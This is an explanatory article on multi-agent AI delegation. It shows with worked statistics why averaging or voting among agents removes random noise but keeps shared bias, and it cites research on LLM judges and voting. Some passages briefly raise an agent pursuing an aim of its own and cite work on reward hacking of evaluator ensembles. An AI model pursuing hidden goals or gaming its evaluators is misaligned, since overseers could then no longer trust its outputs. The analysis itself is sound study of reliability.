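# Why redundancy and voting cancel random errors in AI delegation but not systematic bias

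## What are bias and noise when one AI agent delegates to another?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search or a command line. An agent delegates when it passes all or part of a task to another agent. At each handover, the receiving agent has to interpret a request it didn't write, and its interpretation can miss what the person at the start of the chain wanted. Statisticians divide such errors into bias, the part that recurs whenever the same agent does the same work, and noise, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The distinction matters because a common safeguard, giving one job to several agents and pooling their answers, reduces noise but not any bias the agents share.

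### The delegation pipeline

A delegation pipeline starts with the principal, the person or body whose wishes the work should serve. The principal instructs a managing agent, which breaks the job into parts, writes a brief for each part, hands the briefs to subagents and assembles their results. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* calls this pattern "orchestrator-workers". *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one such team, with one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to check with the lead if a task was unclear. The team also had 60 exact mathematical statements to prove and a grader that checked every submission, whereas an instruction in ordinary words comes with no exact statements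 or grader.

Subagents often know little beyond their brief. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, built search systems in which manager and subagents ran on the same model, but each subagent started with an empty context (the text available to a model when it answers) and returned only its final answer. In one run, the user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. The managing agent, running on GPT-5, wrote a brief asking for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, so the mistake lay entirely in the handover. A brief can also leave out too much. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office work, managing agents told a colleague to create a knowledge-base article but did not pass on the article's text.

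Redundancy means giving the same task to several agents and combining their answers. This can mean taking the average or median of numbers, or a vote between options. Anthropic's guide distinguishes "voting", in which agents all do the same task, from "sectioning", in which they do different parts of a job. Ten subagents that each write a different chapter of a manual are working in parallel but not redundantly, because no chapter has a second draft to check it against.

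### The error of a reading and its three parts

Suppose a principal tells an agent to cut delivery costs "without hurting service". If asked, the principal would say that a 10% cut is acceptable. The instruction contains no number, so the agent has to choose one, and that number is its reading of the instruction. Copies of the agent given the same instruction read it as a 14% cut on average, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average) of 6 percentage points.

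The error of a reading is how far it is above or below what the principal would have wanted. If that is 10%, a reading of 20% has an error of +10 points, and a reading of 8% has an error of −2 points. Error can't be measured against the literal wording, because "without hurting service" fits many numbers, or against the opinions of the other agents, because they may all be wrong together.

Bias has no meaning without a target, and the target can be hard to know. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the bias of language models on tasks with definite targets, such as multiple-choice answers and software tests. The paper acknowledges that the need for a target limits what anyone can measure about open-ended goals. In delegation, the target is often a number that nobody has written down, and it may vary. A principal might say 9% on Monday and 11% on Thursday,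 for example. The textbook treatment adds a separate term for this variation. The paper sets that term to zero, and the delivery example does the same by fixing the target at 10%.

The error on any one run is then a sum:

error = overall bias + task-specific bias + noise

Overall bias is the agent's average signed error over all tasks of a kind, here instructions to cut some cost while protecting something else. Task-specific bias is the additional error the agent makes every time it gets a particular task. It averages to zero over all the tasks because overall bias already includes the average. Noise is the remaining error, which changes when the same agent repeats the same task and averages to zero over many runs.

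Rerunning one task shows the noise directly, as scatter in the results. The average of the reruns settles near 14%, four points above the target, and those four points are the sum of overall bias and task-specific bias. More reruns estimate that sum more precisely but can't separate its two parts. Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 answers per question in most of their experiments. With 30 runs of the delivery instruction, the average reading would be uncertain by about 1.1 points (6 divided by the square root of 30), which is precise enough to detect a four-point bias.

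When an agent runs many tasks once each, its average signed error approaches its overall bias. Task-specific bias and noise both appear as scatter around that average and cannot be separated with a single run per task. Separating all three requires many tasks for which the principal's intended answer is known, called reference cases, and several runs of each. If the agent overshot by 3 points on average across a hundred reference cases, then 3 of the 4 points in the delivery example would be overall bias, and the remaining point would come from something about deliveries or the phrase "without hurting service". Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, proposes the same procedure for panels of language-model judges, using repeated scores to separate a judge's noise from its bias and known answers to separate that bias from the quality of the thing judged.

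If the right answers are missing, reruns reveal noise and nothing else. An agent that replied 14% every single time would look perfectly reliable.

One run can't show whether the mistaken brief about the song came from noise or bias. It was noise if another run would have produced a brief about the book, and bias if another run would have produced the same brief about the song. The pattern across books suggests bias. Stojanovska and colleagues found that when GPT-5 was allowed or required to delegate and the book was newer than its training data, only 4 to 6% of the details it added about the medium (book, film, song) were correct.

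### Bias squared plus variance

A common measure of error is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors over all runs. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and gives large errors more weight, so an error of 8 points counts four times as much as an error of 4. Variance measures noise and is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so a standard deviation of 6 means a variance of 36.

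Mean squared error splits exactly into the two kinds. Write R for a reading, T for the target and m for the average reading on the task. Then R − T = (R − m) + (m − T), and squaring gives:

(R − T)² = (R − m)² + 2(R − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Over many runs R − m averages to zero and m − T is a constant, so the middle term drops out and:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

In the delivery example, the bias is 14 − 10 = 4, and its square is 16. Adding the variance of 36 gives a mean squared error of 52. The square root of that, about 7.2 points, is the size of a typical miss. Bias here means the whole lasting error on this one task. Across many tasks, the same cancellation splits the bias term in two, so the mean squared error is the square of the overall bias, plus the variance of the task-specific biases, plus the average variance of the noise.

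Noise therefore makes up 36/52, or 69%, of the error in the example. Hägele and colleagues call this fraction "error-incoherence" and use it to study whether language models' failures are mostly consistent or mostly erratic. When the fraction is that high, anyone who sees a single run can miss a bias. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one in four comes out below 10%, and a principal who saw only one of those would conclude that the agent was too cautious.

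In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the psychologist describes bias as the average of error and noise as its variability, and calls the two equivalent in the mathematics of accuracy. This equivalence holds as long as squared error measures what the principal cares about. Squared error counts a cut that is ten points too deep the same as one that is ten points too shallow, but a principal who loses customers to late parcels may well consider the deeper cut worse.

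Many of an agent's interpretations are categories rather than numbers, such as whether "the customer" means the shop or the shopper. Bias and noise can still be distinguished in these cases. In multiple-choice tasks, Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the tendency to pick one specific wrong option and variance as the tendency to scatter among the options. They replace squared distance with a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

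Bias does not imply intent. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein picture five friends at a shooting arcade who share one rifle and whose shots all land close together, away from the bull's-eye. They call the team biased, though every member aimed at the centre and a bent sight could explain the misses. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and adds that its causes can be known or unknown. An agent that reads "cut costs" as 14% may have absorbed the habit from business writing full of ambitious targets. It may also be pursuing an aim of its own, and Hägele and colleagues link bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. The arithmetic is the same in either case. Anthropic's *Patterns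 and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that even harmless quirks of single agents might compound into unwanted results for the whole system.

### What counts as a rerun

The split between bias and noise depends on what an investigator holds fixed between runs. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* defines the standard laboratory terms for this. Under repeatability conditions the procedure, operators, equipment and location all stay the same, while under reproducibility conditions the operators and locations differ. For a language model, the narrowest rerun is a second call with the same prompt (the text the model receives). A wider definition of a rerun also includes calls with a reworded prompt, and a still wider one includes calls to other models.

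Suppose the delivery readings had come from two wordings of the instruction, each used in half the runs. Wording A mentions the saving first, and its readings average 18%. Wording B mentions service first, and its readings average 10%. The variance within each wording is 20. The pooled readings still have an average of 14% and a variance of 36. The gap between the two wordings' averages contributes the other 16 of that variance.

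| Runs included | Average reading | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wordings, half each | 14% | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Wording A only | 18% | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| Wording B only | 10% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The effect of the wording is noise in the first row, but it is bias in a pipeline that always sends wording A. Such a pipeline could run a thousand times without any sign of the bias.

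Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated scores for 120 pieces of student writing, as if three models had each rated every piece five times under each of four prompts. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with reliability coefficients of .91 to .94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability of a single rating fell to .74 when the estimate also included variation across acceptable prompts and models. Kishore chose the size of each effect in advance, so the figures show how the arithmetic works but are not evidence about real models.

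Real models show this gap. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had language models sort statements about values and found that its estimates were already fairly steady after three repeated runs. But GPT-5.1 gave a very different profile when the prompt was paraphrased. On a scale where 1 means the same ordering, the rank correlation between profiles was 0.099 at the sampling setting that minimises randomness and 0.302 at a setting that allows more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined a safety benchmark in which models judge other models' answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while chance differences between identical calls accounted for less than 0.5%. Rerunning a single judge would have measured only those chance differences.

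People who study human judgment distinguish bias from noise differently. Some judges consistently hand down harsher sentences than others for the same crime. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* calls this difference "level noise", following Kahneman and his co-authors, whereas Arbuzov counts everything that stays with a judge as bias. Both usages make sense, because the right label depends on how the judge is chosen. A judge's severity is a matter of luck for a defendant who is assigned a judge at random, but it is a permanent feature of the court in a town with one judge. Likewise, a model's lasting tendency to err in one direction is noise to a principal whose tasks each go to a randomly chosen model, and bias to a principal who always uses that model.

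The narrow definition of noise is the relevant one for redundancy among copies of one agent, because the copies share a model and usually a brief. Any error that comes from the shared model or wording affects every copy, so it counts as bias. A wider definition would count some of that error as noise, but only the part that varies between models or wordings. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into all the simulated models, and checks of consistency across runs, prompts and models all failed to reveal it. Kishore detected it only by testing whether the gap between the models' scores and those of human raters grew with answer length.

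## Why does averaging several agents remove noise but leave shared bias?

When several agents carry out the same instruction, some err too high and others too low, and averaging their results partly cancels those errors. An error that every agent makes in the same direction remains in the average because no opposite error offsets it.

The classic demonstration of random errors cancelling is Galton (1907), *Vox Populi*, which analysed 787 entries to a competition at a cattle show in Plymouth to guess what a live ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The middle guess was within 1% of the true weight. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's worksheets to correct some errors in the published figures. The ox weighed 1,197 lb, and the average guess was also 1,197 lb. Individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If the entrants'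 errors were unrelated, the average of 787 guesses would have a standard deviation of only about 2 lb. But the result also required the entrants to have almost no shared bias. If a rumour had raised every guess by 50 lb, the average would have been 50 lb too high, however many people entered.

### The error of an average

Suppose N copies of an agent read the same instruction. Write T for the target, b for the bias the copies share, and eᵢ for the noise in agent i's reading. Each reading is T + b + eᵢ, so the average misses the target by:

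error of the average = b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)/N

Averaging N copies of the shared bias b gives b again. The noise terms differ from agent to agent, so they can offset each other. Since the noise averages zero over many runs, the mean squared error is b² plus the variance of the averaged noise.

To find that variance, square the sum e₁ + … + e_N. The result contains N squares, each of which averages s² (the noise variance of one agent), and N(N−1) products of two different agents' noise. Each product averages r·s², where r is the noise correlation. It is 0 when one agent's noise is no guide to another's, and 1 when all the agents have identical noise. Dividing by N² gives:

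variance of the averaged noise = [N·s² + N(N−1)·r·s²]/N² = r·s² + (1−r)·s²/N

and therefore:

mean squared error of the average = b² + r·s² + (1−r)·s²/N

The first term is the shared bias, the second is the noise the agents have in common, and the third is the noise each agent has to itself. Only the third term contains N, so only it shrinks as the group grows. Afrin and Shihab (2026) use the same variance formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for groups of language models that score other models' answers. They point out that if the agents are equally noisy, r can be the average correlation over all pairs, so the pairs need not be equally correlated.

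In the delivery-cost example, the bias is 4 points and the noise variance is 36, so one agent has a mean squared error of 52.

| Agents | Mean squared error, r = 0 | Mean squared error, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 4 | 25 | 31.8 |
| 9 | 20 | 28 |
| 36 | 17 | 25.8 |
| Limit for very large groups | 16 | 25 |

If the agents' noise is uncorrelated, averaging nine agents lowers the mean squared error from 52 to 20. Averaging 36 lowers it only to 17, and no number of agents can lower it below 16, the square of the bias. In percentage points, the typical miss falls from 7.2 with one agent to 4.5 with nine and 4.1 with 36, and it never falls below 4. If the noise has a correlation of 0.25 between agents, averaging nine lowers the mean squared error only to 28.

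The benefit of redundancy depends on how much of the initial error is noise and how much is shared bias. With no bias, averaging nine agents with unrelated noise would cut the mean squared error from 36 to 4, a fall of 89%. If the agents also shared a bias of 10 points, averaging would cut it from 136 to 104, a fall of 24%.

### Where shared noise comes from

When several copies of a model receive exactly the same text, each makes its random choices separately, so their noise should be nearly uncorrelated. Correlated noise comes from things that change between runs but reach all the agents at once, such as a web page they all consult or the brief the managing agent writes for that run. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that language-model agents are not independent voters because they often share training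 data, biases from later training, and prompts that steer them towards the same answer. Among copies of one agent, the first two count as bias, and a prompt adds correlated noise only if it changes between runs.

The difference in average reading between the two wordings of the delivery instruction accounted for 16 of the total variance of 36. Suppose the managing agent picks a wording at random each time it writes a brief. If it writes a separate brief for each of nine subagents, their noise is unrelated and the mean squared error is 20. If it copies one brief to all nine, they share 16/36 of their noise, so r is 0.44 and the error is 16 + 16 + 20/9, or about 34. The model, the instruction and the number of agents are the same in both cases. Separate briefs remove most of the effect of wording here, but not the 16 that comes from bias.

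In principle, r can also be negative, which would make errors cancel faster than if they were independent. *Combining Forecasts*, a review of studies that pooled predictions, calls this ideal but reports that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly.

### The effective number of agents

The cost of correlation is easier to picture as a number of agents. The average of n agents with unrelated noise has a noise variance of s²/n. Setting this equal to the variance for N correlated agents and solving for n gives the effective number of agents:

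effective number = N/(1 + (N−1)r)

For nine agents with r = 0.25, the effective number is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 9/3 = 3. Averaging three agents with unrelated noise leaves a noise variance of 12, and adding the squared bias of 16 gives the 28 in the table. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 4 here. Afrin and Shihab credit the formula to Kish, who published it in 1965.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, use the ceiling of 1/r to argue for small panels of model judges. They take correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 as typical of different models, and conclude that the effective size levels off at two or three judges. That conclusion is a little too strong for a correlation of 0.3, where three judges are worth 1.9 uncorrelated ones and ten are worth 2.7. The extra seven still add something, though not much for their cost.

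Measurements on real models give similarly small numbers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges and the first five equivalent to 1.96. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open-weight judges, which made them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

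These correlations describe errors across many questions, not across reruns of one question. Two models that always fail on the same questions share a task-specific bias, but because that bias varies from question to question, it counts as correlated noise in the formula. The effective number therefore accounts for shared task-specific bias when r comes from a varied set of tasks. It leaves out the overall bias, which is the same on every task and must still be added as b².

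Forecasters knew about this limit long before language models. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits on their combined precision as "remarkably low". In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) examined predictions of US economic growth from four leading econometric models between 1971 and 1982. The models had little overall bias, as none of their average errors differed significantly from zero, but the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

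Their figures allow a rough check of the formula. For forecasts of total output in current prices one quarter ahead, the four models had an average mean squared error of 20.1 and an average error correlation of 0.86. At that correlation, four forecasters are equivalent to 1.12 forecasters with unrelated errors, so averaging them should reduce the mean squared error to about 18.0. It actually fell to 18.2. If the models' errors had been unrelated, it would have fallen to about 5.

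Clemen and Winkler found that a simple average of forecasts did better than a weighted average that favored forecasters whose past errors were small and less like the others'. Across their eight test settings, the mean squared error of the simple average was 17.6% lower, on average, than that of the standard version of the weighting method. When errors are highly correlated, small mistakes in the estimated correlations produce extreme weights. In one case, with weights based on only five past observations, the four forecasts of growth lay between 3.3% and 8.5% and actual growth was 6.8%, but the weighted combination was −9.0%.

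### Medians and trimmed means

A pipeline can use the median instead of the average, or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme readings and averages the rest. Both limit the effect of an outlier, but neither removes a shared bias, because adding the same amount to every reading shifts the result by that amount.

Call the rule A, and suppose that adding a constant c to every input adds c to the result:

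A(x₁ + c, …, x_N + c) = A(x₁, …, x_N) + c

The median has this property because adding c to every reading leaves their order unchanged, so the same agent stays in the middle with a reading c higher. A trimmed mean has it because the rule drops the same agents as before and the average of the remaining readings rises by c. A weighted average has it if the weights add up to 1. Now put in the readings T + eᵢ + b:

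A(T + e₁ + b, …, T + e_N + b) = A(T + e₁, …, T + e_N) + b

The first term on the right is what the rule would return if the agents had the same noise but no shared bias. The actual result differs from it by b, for any number of agents and any pattern of noise.

A rule can avoid the proof's conclusion only if it responds differently when all its inputs shift together. Two examples are a cap that rejects any cut above 12% and a correction that subtracts four points from every answer. Both need a number from outside the group, and that number helps only if it reflects what the principal wants.

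A median protects a group from a faulty minority. Suppose eight agents read the delivery instruction as 14% and a ninth returns 95% after misreading a table. The average is 23% and the median is 14%. The median discards the one agent's mistake but keeps the four-point error of the other eight. Acharya and colleagues studied this kind of fault in panels of model judges, where the software records zeros if it cannot parse a judge's output. Their smallest judge failed this way on 33% of the multilingual items in one dataset. They replaced the average with the geometric median, a version of the median for judges that each give several scores at once, and proved a limit on its error as long as corrupted judges are a minority. They also assumed that working judges are right on average, so the proof does not cover shared bias.

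When nothing is broken and the noise follows a bell curve, the median is less accurate than the average. For nine unrelated readings, the median has a variance of about 6, compared with 4 for the average, so the mean squared error in the delivery example would be 22 instead of 20. Lopsided noise can also make the median less accurate, as it did in Galton's weight-guessing contest. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would condemn any other value as too high or too low. But the low guesses tended to be further off than the high ones. By Wallis's corrected figures, the median was 1,208 lb, which was 11 lb too heavy, while the average was exactly right. Trimming the extreme guesses moved the average towards the median and made it less accurate.

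### Arbuzov's model of a panel

The formula so far has a single bias that every agent shares in full, but Arbuzov's model of decision systems allows for partial sharing. Each evaluator's score is the true quality of the thing judged, plus a lasting bias, plus fresh noise. The bias has a common part shared by all evaluators, a panel part shared within a panel but varying between panels, and an individual part specific to each evaluator. If all language models overrated long answers, that would be a common bias. If a panel consisted of models trained on the same data, and those models all overrated bullet points, that would be a panel bias.

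Averaging does not change the common part. The sum of the panel and individual parts varies from one evaluator to another, and the bias correlation ρ is the panel part's share of that variance. Averaging k evaluators leaves a fraction ρ + (1−ρ)/k of the variance. This is the noise formula with ρ in place of r, so the effective number of evaluators is k/(1 + (k−1)ρ).

Arbuzov works through a panel of twelve evaluators trained so alike that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging them reduces bias only as much as averaging 12/10.9, or 1.1, evaluators with independent biases would. Their noise is unrelated, so its standard deviation falls to 1/√12, or 0.29, of one member's, while that of the varying part of the bias falls only to 0.95. A panel of three already reduces the noise variance to 33% of one member's and the bias variance to 93%, and expanding it to twelve reduces them to 8% and 91%.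 Arbuzov chose the 0.9 as an illustration and acknowledges that none of the model's bias parameters come from a real panel.

In the model, noise shared by a whole panel acts like bias in any one decision, because both add the same amount to every member's score and averaging doesn't remove it. They differ only over repeated decisions, because shared noise takes a new value each time and bias does not. A principal who delegates a task many times can therefore average out the shared noise by pooling results from separate occasions.

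When a pipeline uses average scores to pick a winner, such as the best of several drafts, the winner's score tends to be too high. Averaging over more judges reduces this overstatement, but shared bias limits the reduction. Arbuzov calculates the effect for twenty equally good models, scored by judges whose noise is twice as large as their biases towards particular models. If the judges' biases are unrelated, ten judges reduce the overstatement to 32% of its size with a single judge. If the biases correlate at 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 51%, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 43%.

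### More consistent, but not much more correct

Adding agents to the delivery task makes their average vary less from run to run, but it still centers on the wrong value. If the agents' noise is unrelated, the standard deviation falls from 6 points for one agent to 1 point for the average of 36. A single reading comes out below the 10% target about one time in four, while the average of 36 does so about once in 30,000 runs.

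The usual margin of error can make this worse. A principal who averages four agents' estimates and gets 14% would calculate a 95% range of roughly 8% to 20%, which includes the right answer. With 36 agents and the same average, the range narrows to roughly 12% to 16% and excludes it. The range accounts for noise but not shared bias, so a principal who relies on it to locate the right answer will be more confident in a wrong estimate with 36 agents than with four.

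Shared noise makes the margin too narrow as well. With r = 0.25, the spread among nine readings from one run reflects only the unshared three-quarters of the noise variance. A principal who used that spread would estimate the standard deviation of the average at 1.7 points, when it is actually 3.5. The typical miss, including the bias, is 5.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports the same mistake in evaluations by model judges. A test that treated all the judges' votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. In one example, the result from 1,000 votes was statistically significant at the conventional threshold under that test, but not after the calculation allowed for correlation.

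With enough separate runs, more careful statistics can correct the margin for shared noise, but pooling agents is no better than rerunning one agent at revealing a shared bias. If the principal had wanted a 14% cut, the agents' readings would be the same and their bias would be zero. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that any error common to all model judges can be reassigned to the true quality of the answer without changing any score. Detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption about the judges.

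## When does a majority vote correct errors, and when does it entrench them?

Averaging leaves a shared bias at its original size, whereas the effect of a majority vote depends on which answer a single agent gives most often to the question. With the same agents and the same bias, a vote can make the right answer almost certain on one question and the wrong answer almost certain on another.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

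The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result on majority voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its assumptions in modern terms. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, which is greater than one half, and their errors are statistically independent. If the group has an odd number of members, so that ties can't happen, the majority's probability of being correct increases as the group grows and approaches 1. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 89.6% of the time, and in a group of nine, 98%.

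Adding two voters to a group of odd size N shows why one half is the dividing line. The newcomers can change the result only if a single vote separates the two sides. If the right answer is one vote behind, both newcomers must be right to save it. If it is one vote ahead, both must be wrong to defeat it. Write m for (N−1)/2 and C(N, m) for the number of ways to choose m voters from N. The change in the probability of a correct majority is then:

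C(N, m) × [p(1−p)]^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

Every factor except the last is positive, so the two extra voters help if p is above one half and hurt if it is below. When p is below one half, the probability of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows. For example, nine voters who are each right 20% of the time produce a correct majority only 2% of the time.

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never influence one another can still err together because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. The errors of one agent's copies tend to coincide across many tasks, but on a single task with a fixed brief their votes are independent. The theorem can therefore be applied one task at a time, with p as the agent's probability of being right on that task. But p must then exceed one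 half on every task, including those with a misleading brief, and an agent that is usually right can easily fail that condition.

### The delivery instruction put to a vote

Suppose the managing agent has nine subagents vote on whether a cut above 12% is acceptable, instead of asking each for a number. The principal wants 10%, so the intended answer is no. Each subagent votes yes if it reads the instruction as meaning a cut above 12%. The readings average 14% with a standard deviation of 6 points, so if they follow a bell curve, a single agent has about a 37% chance of reading the instruction as below 12% and voting correctly. A majority vote of nine agents is right about 21% of the time, and a majority vote of 35 is right about 6% of the time.

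The vote increases the error because a single agent is right only when noise happens to push its reading below 12%, and pooling the readings removes the noise. Averaging has the same effect as voting, so if the managing agent compared the average of the nine numbers with 12%, it would be right only 16% of the time.

On other questions, the same bias does no such damage:

| Question | Intended answer | One agent right | Majority of nine right |
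|---|---|---|---|
| Is a cut above 8% acceptable? | Yes | 84% | 99% |
| Is a cut above 12% acceptable? | No | 37% | 21% |
| Is a cut above 16% acceptable? | No | 63% | 79% |

Voting entrenches the error only if the threshold lies between the 10% that the principal wants and the 14% that the agents typically read. At any other threshold, the typical reading is on the correct side and more voters help. The principal can't tell from the vote count which situation applies, because on average 63% of the agents agree on both the 12% question, where the majority is wrong, and the 16% question, where it is right.

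Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found the same effect among people. They asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of estimating a price above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so the vote counted the same knowledge once for every voter.

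A pipeline can also require more than a simple majority. If seven of the nine subagents had to approve before the cut could exceed 12%, the group would correctly refuse 71% of the time instead of 21%. The stricter rule would also reduce how often the group correctly approves a cut above 8%, from 99% to 84%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, chose such thresholds based on measured error rates and how harmful wrong approvals are relative to wrong refusals. Across committees drawn from 28 language models, these thresholds reduced the expected loss by 15.7% compared with majority voting. But they measured the error rates on cases with known answers, and the principal in the delivery example has no such cases.

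### Why average accuracy is the wrong test

Voting can fail to improve an agent's accuracy even when that accuracy, averaged over many tasks, is above 50%. Each vote decides a single task, and the average can include tasks on which the agent is usually wrong.

Take an agent that faces only yes-or-no questions. It is right 90% of the time on 60% of its tasks and 40% of the time on the rest, so its average accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. A large vote will almost always be right on the first 60% of tasks and almost always wrong on the others, so its accuracy tends to 60%. The decline isn't steady:

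| Voters | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 9 | 71% |
| 25 | 66% |
| 101 | 61% |

Three voters do slightly better than one because voting quickly removes the rare errors on the easy tasks, while accuracy on the hard tasks falls more slowly. A developer who tried three agents, saw an improvement and scaled up to a hundred would get worse results than with a single agent. If the agent had been right 70% of the time on every task, nine voters would have reached 90% accuracy.

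Average accuracy can also be misleading in the other direction. An agent that is right 60% of the time on four-fifths of its tasks, and never right on the rest, has an average accuracy of 48%, but the accuracy of a majority vote among its copies approaches 80% as the number of copies grows.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, analyze a plurality vote, in which the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. They prove that if the agents' answers are independent once the task is fixed, the vote's accuracy converges, as agents are added, to the share of tasks on which a single agent gives the right answer more often than any other. With more than two options, an agent doesn't have to be right half the time, and errors scattered over several wrong answers do much less harm than errors concentrated on one.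 If an agent gives the right answer 35% of the time and three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 20% of the time, a large vote will find the right answer. If it is right 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a large vote will choose that wrong answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the prediction on 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) in teams of up to 30. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single agent answered 34.3% correctly, while at least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4%. Voting achieved almost none of that possible improvement. Across the mathematics, science and knowledge tests, the formula predicted the vote's accuracy to within half a percentage point on average. The prompts required most of the models to answer before explaining, so the result applies to quick answers. Models that reason first may spread their answers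 differently.

A vote makes no difference on a task that an agent always gets right or always gets wrong, and many models' answers vary little between samples. Li and Hai had models approve or reject items in four kinds of checking task, such as verifying claims and reviewing code. Errors in repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking a majority of three samples reduced the expected loss by only 0.001, compared with an average loss of about 0.6 for majority votes across all the committees tested. Their formula implies that if agents are each wrong 20% of the time and every pair's errors have a correlation of 0.84, even an infinitely large majority vote would be wrong about 18% of the time.

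Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem in which larger groups do better than smaller ones but never become infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version allows voters' accuracy to fall below one half on some tasks, as long as accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. The agent with 70% average accuracy fails this condition because it has no tasks at 60% to balance those at 40%, so its majority vote can become less accurate as the group grows.

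### MAKER: a million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* how much voting can achieve when agents are nearly always right. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Over that many moves, an agent that made one error per thousand would make about a thousand errors. In earlier tests, leading models working alone on the whole puzzle usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

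MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. In the full run, each agent was a new call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns one move and the resulting position, and the next agent starts from there. For each move, the system collects answers from several agents until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

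The probability that the right answer wins such a race has a simple form. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains a right votes and b wrong ones, where a − b = k, so its probability is pᵃ(1−p)ᵇ. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a mirror-image sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1−p)ᵃpᵇ. The original sequence is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair of sequences, so it gives the odds on the right answer, and:

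probability that the right answer wins = 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

To complete the puzzle, the right answer has to win every race. With one error per thousand votes, the formula gives these chances of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake:

| Required lead k | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Increasing k by one divides the chance of a wrong decision on any step by roughly p/(1−p), which is 999 here. A task could therefore have about a thousand times as many steps and need only one more vote of lead. In general, completing s steps without error with probability t requires a lead of about:

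k = ln(s/ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1−p))

The required lead k grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps. A single agent's accuracy, p, matters far more. At p = 0.6, a million steps with a 95% chance of success would need a lead of 42 and about 210 votes per step. When p is below one half, no lead is large enough, and a larger k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In the delivery vote, where p is 0.37, a required lead of three would produce the right answer about 17% of the time, and a lead of ten less than 1% of the time.

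Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on samples of single moves and calculated that GPT-4.1 mini needed k = 3. They then ran the full puzzle, and the system completed all of the more than one million moves correctly.

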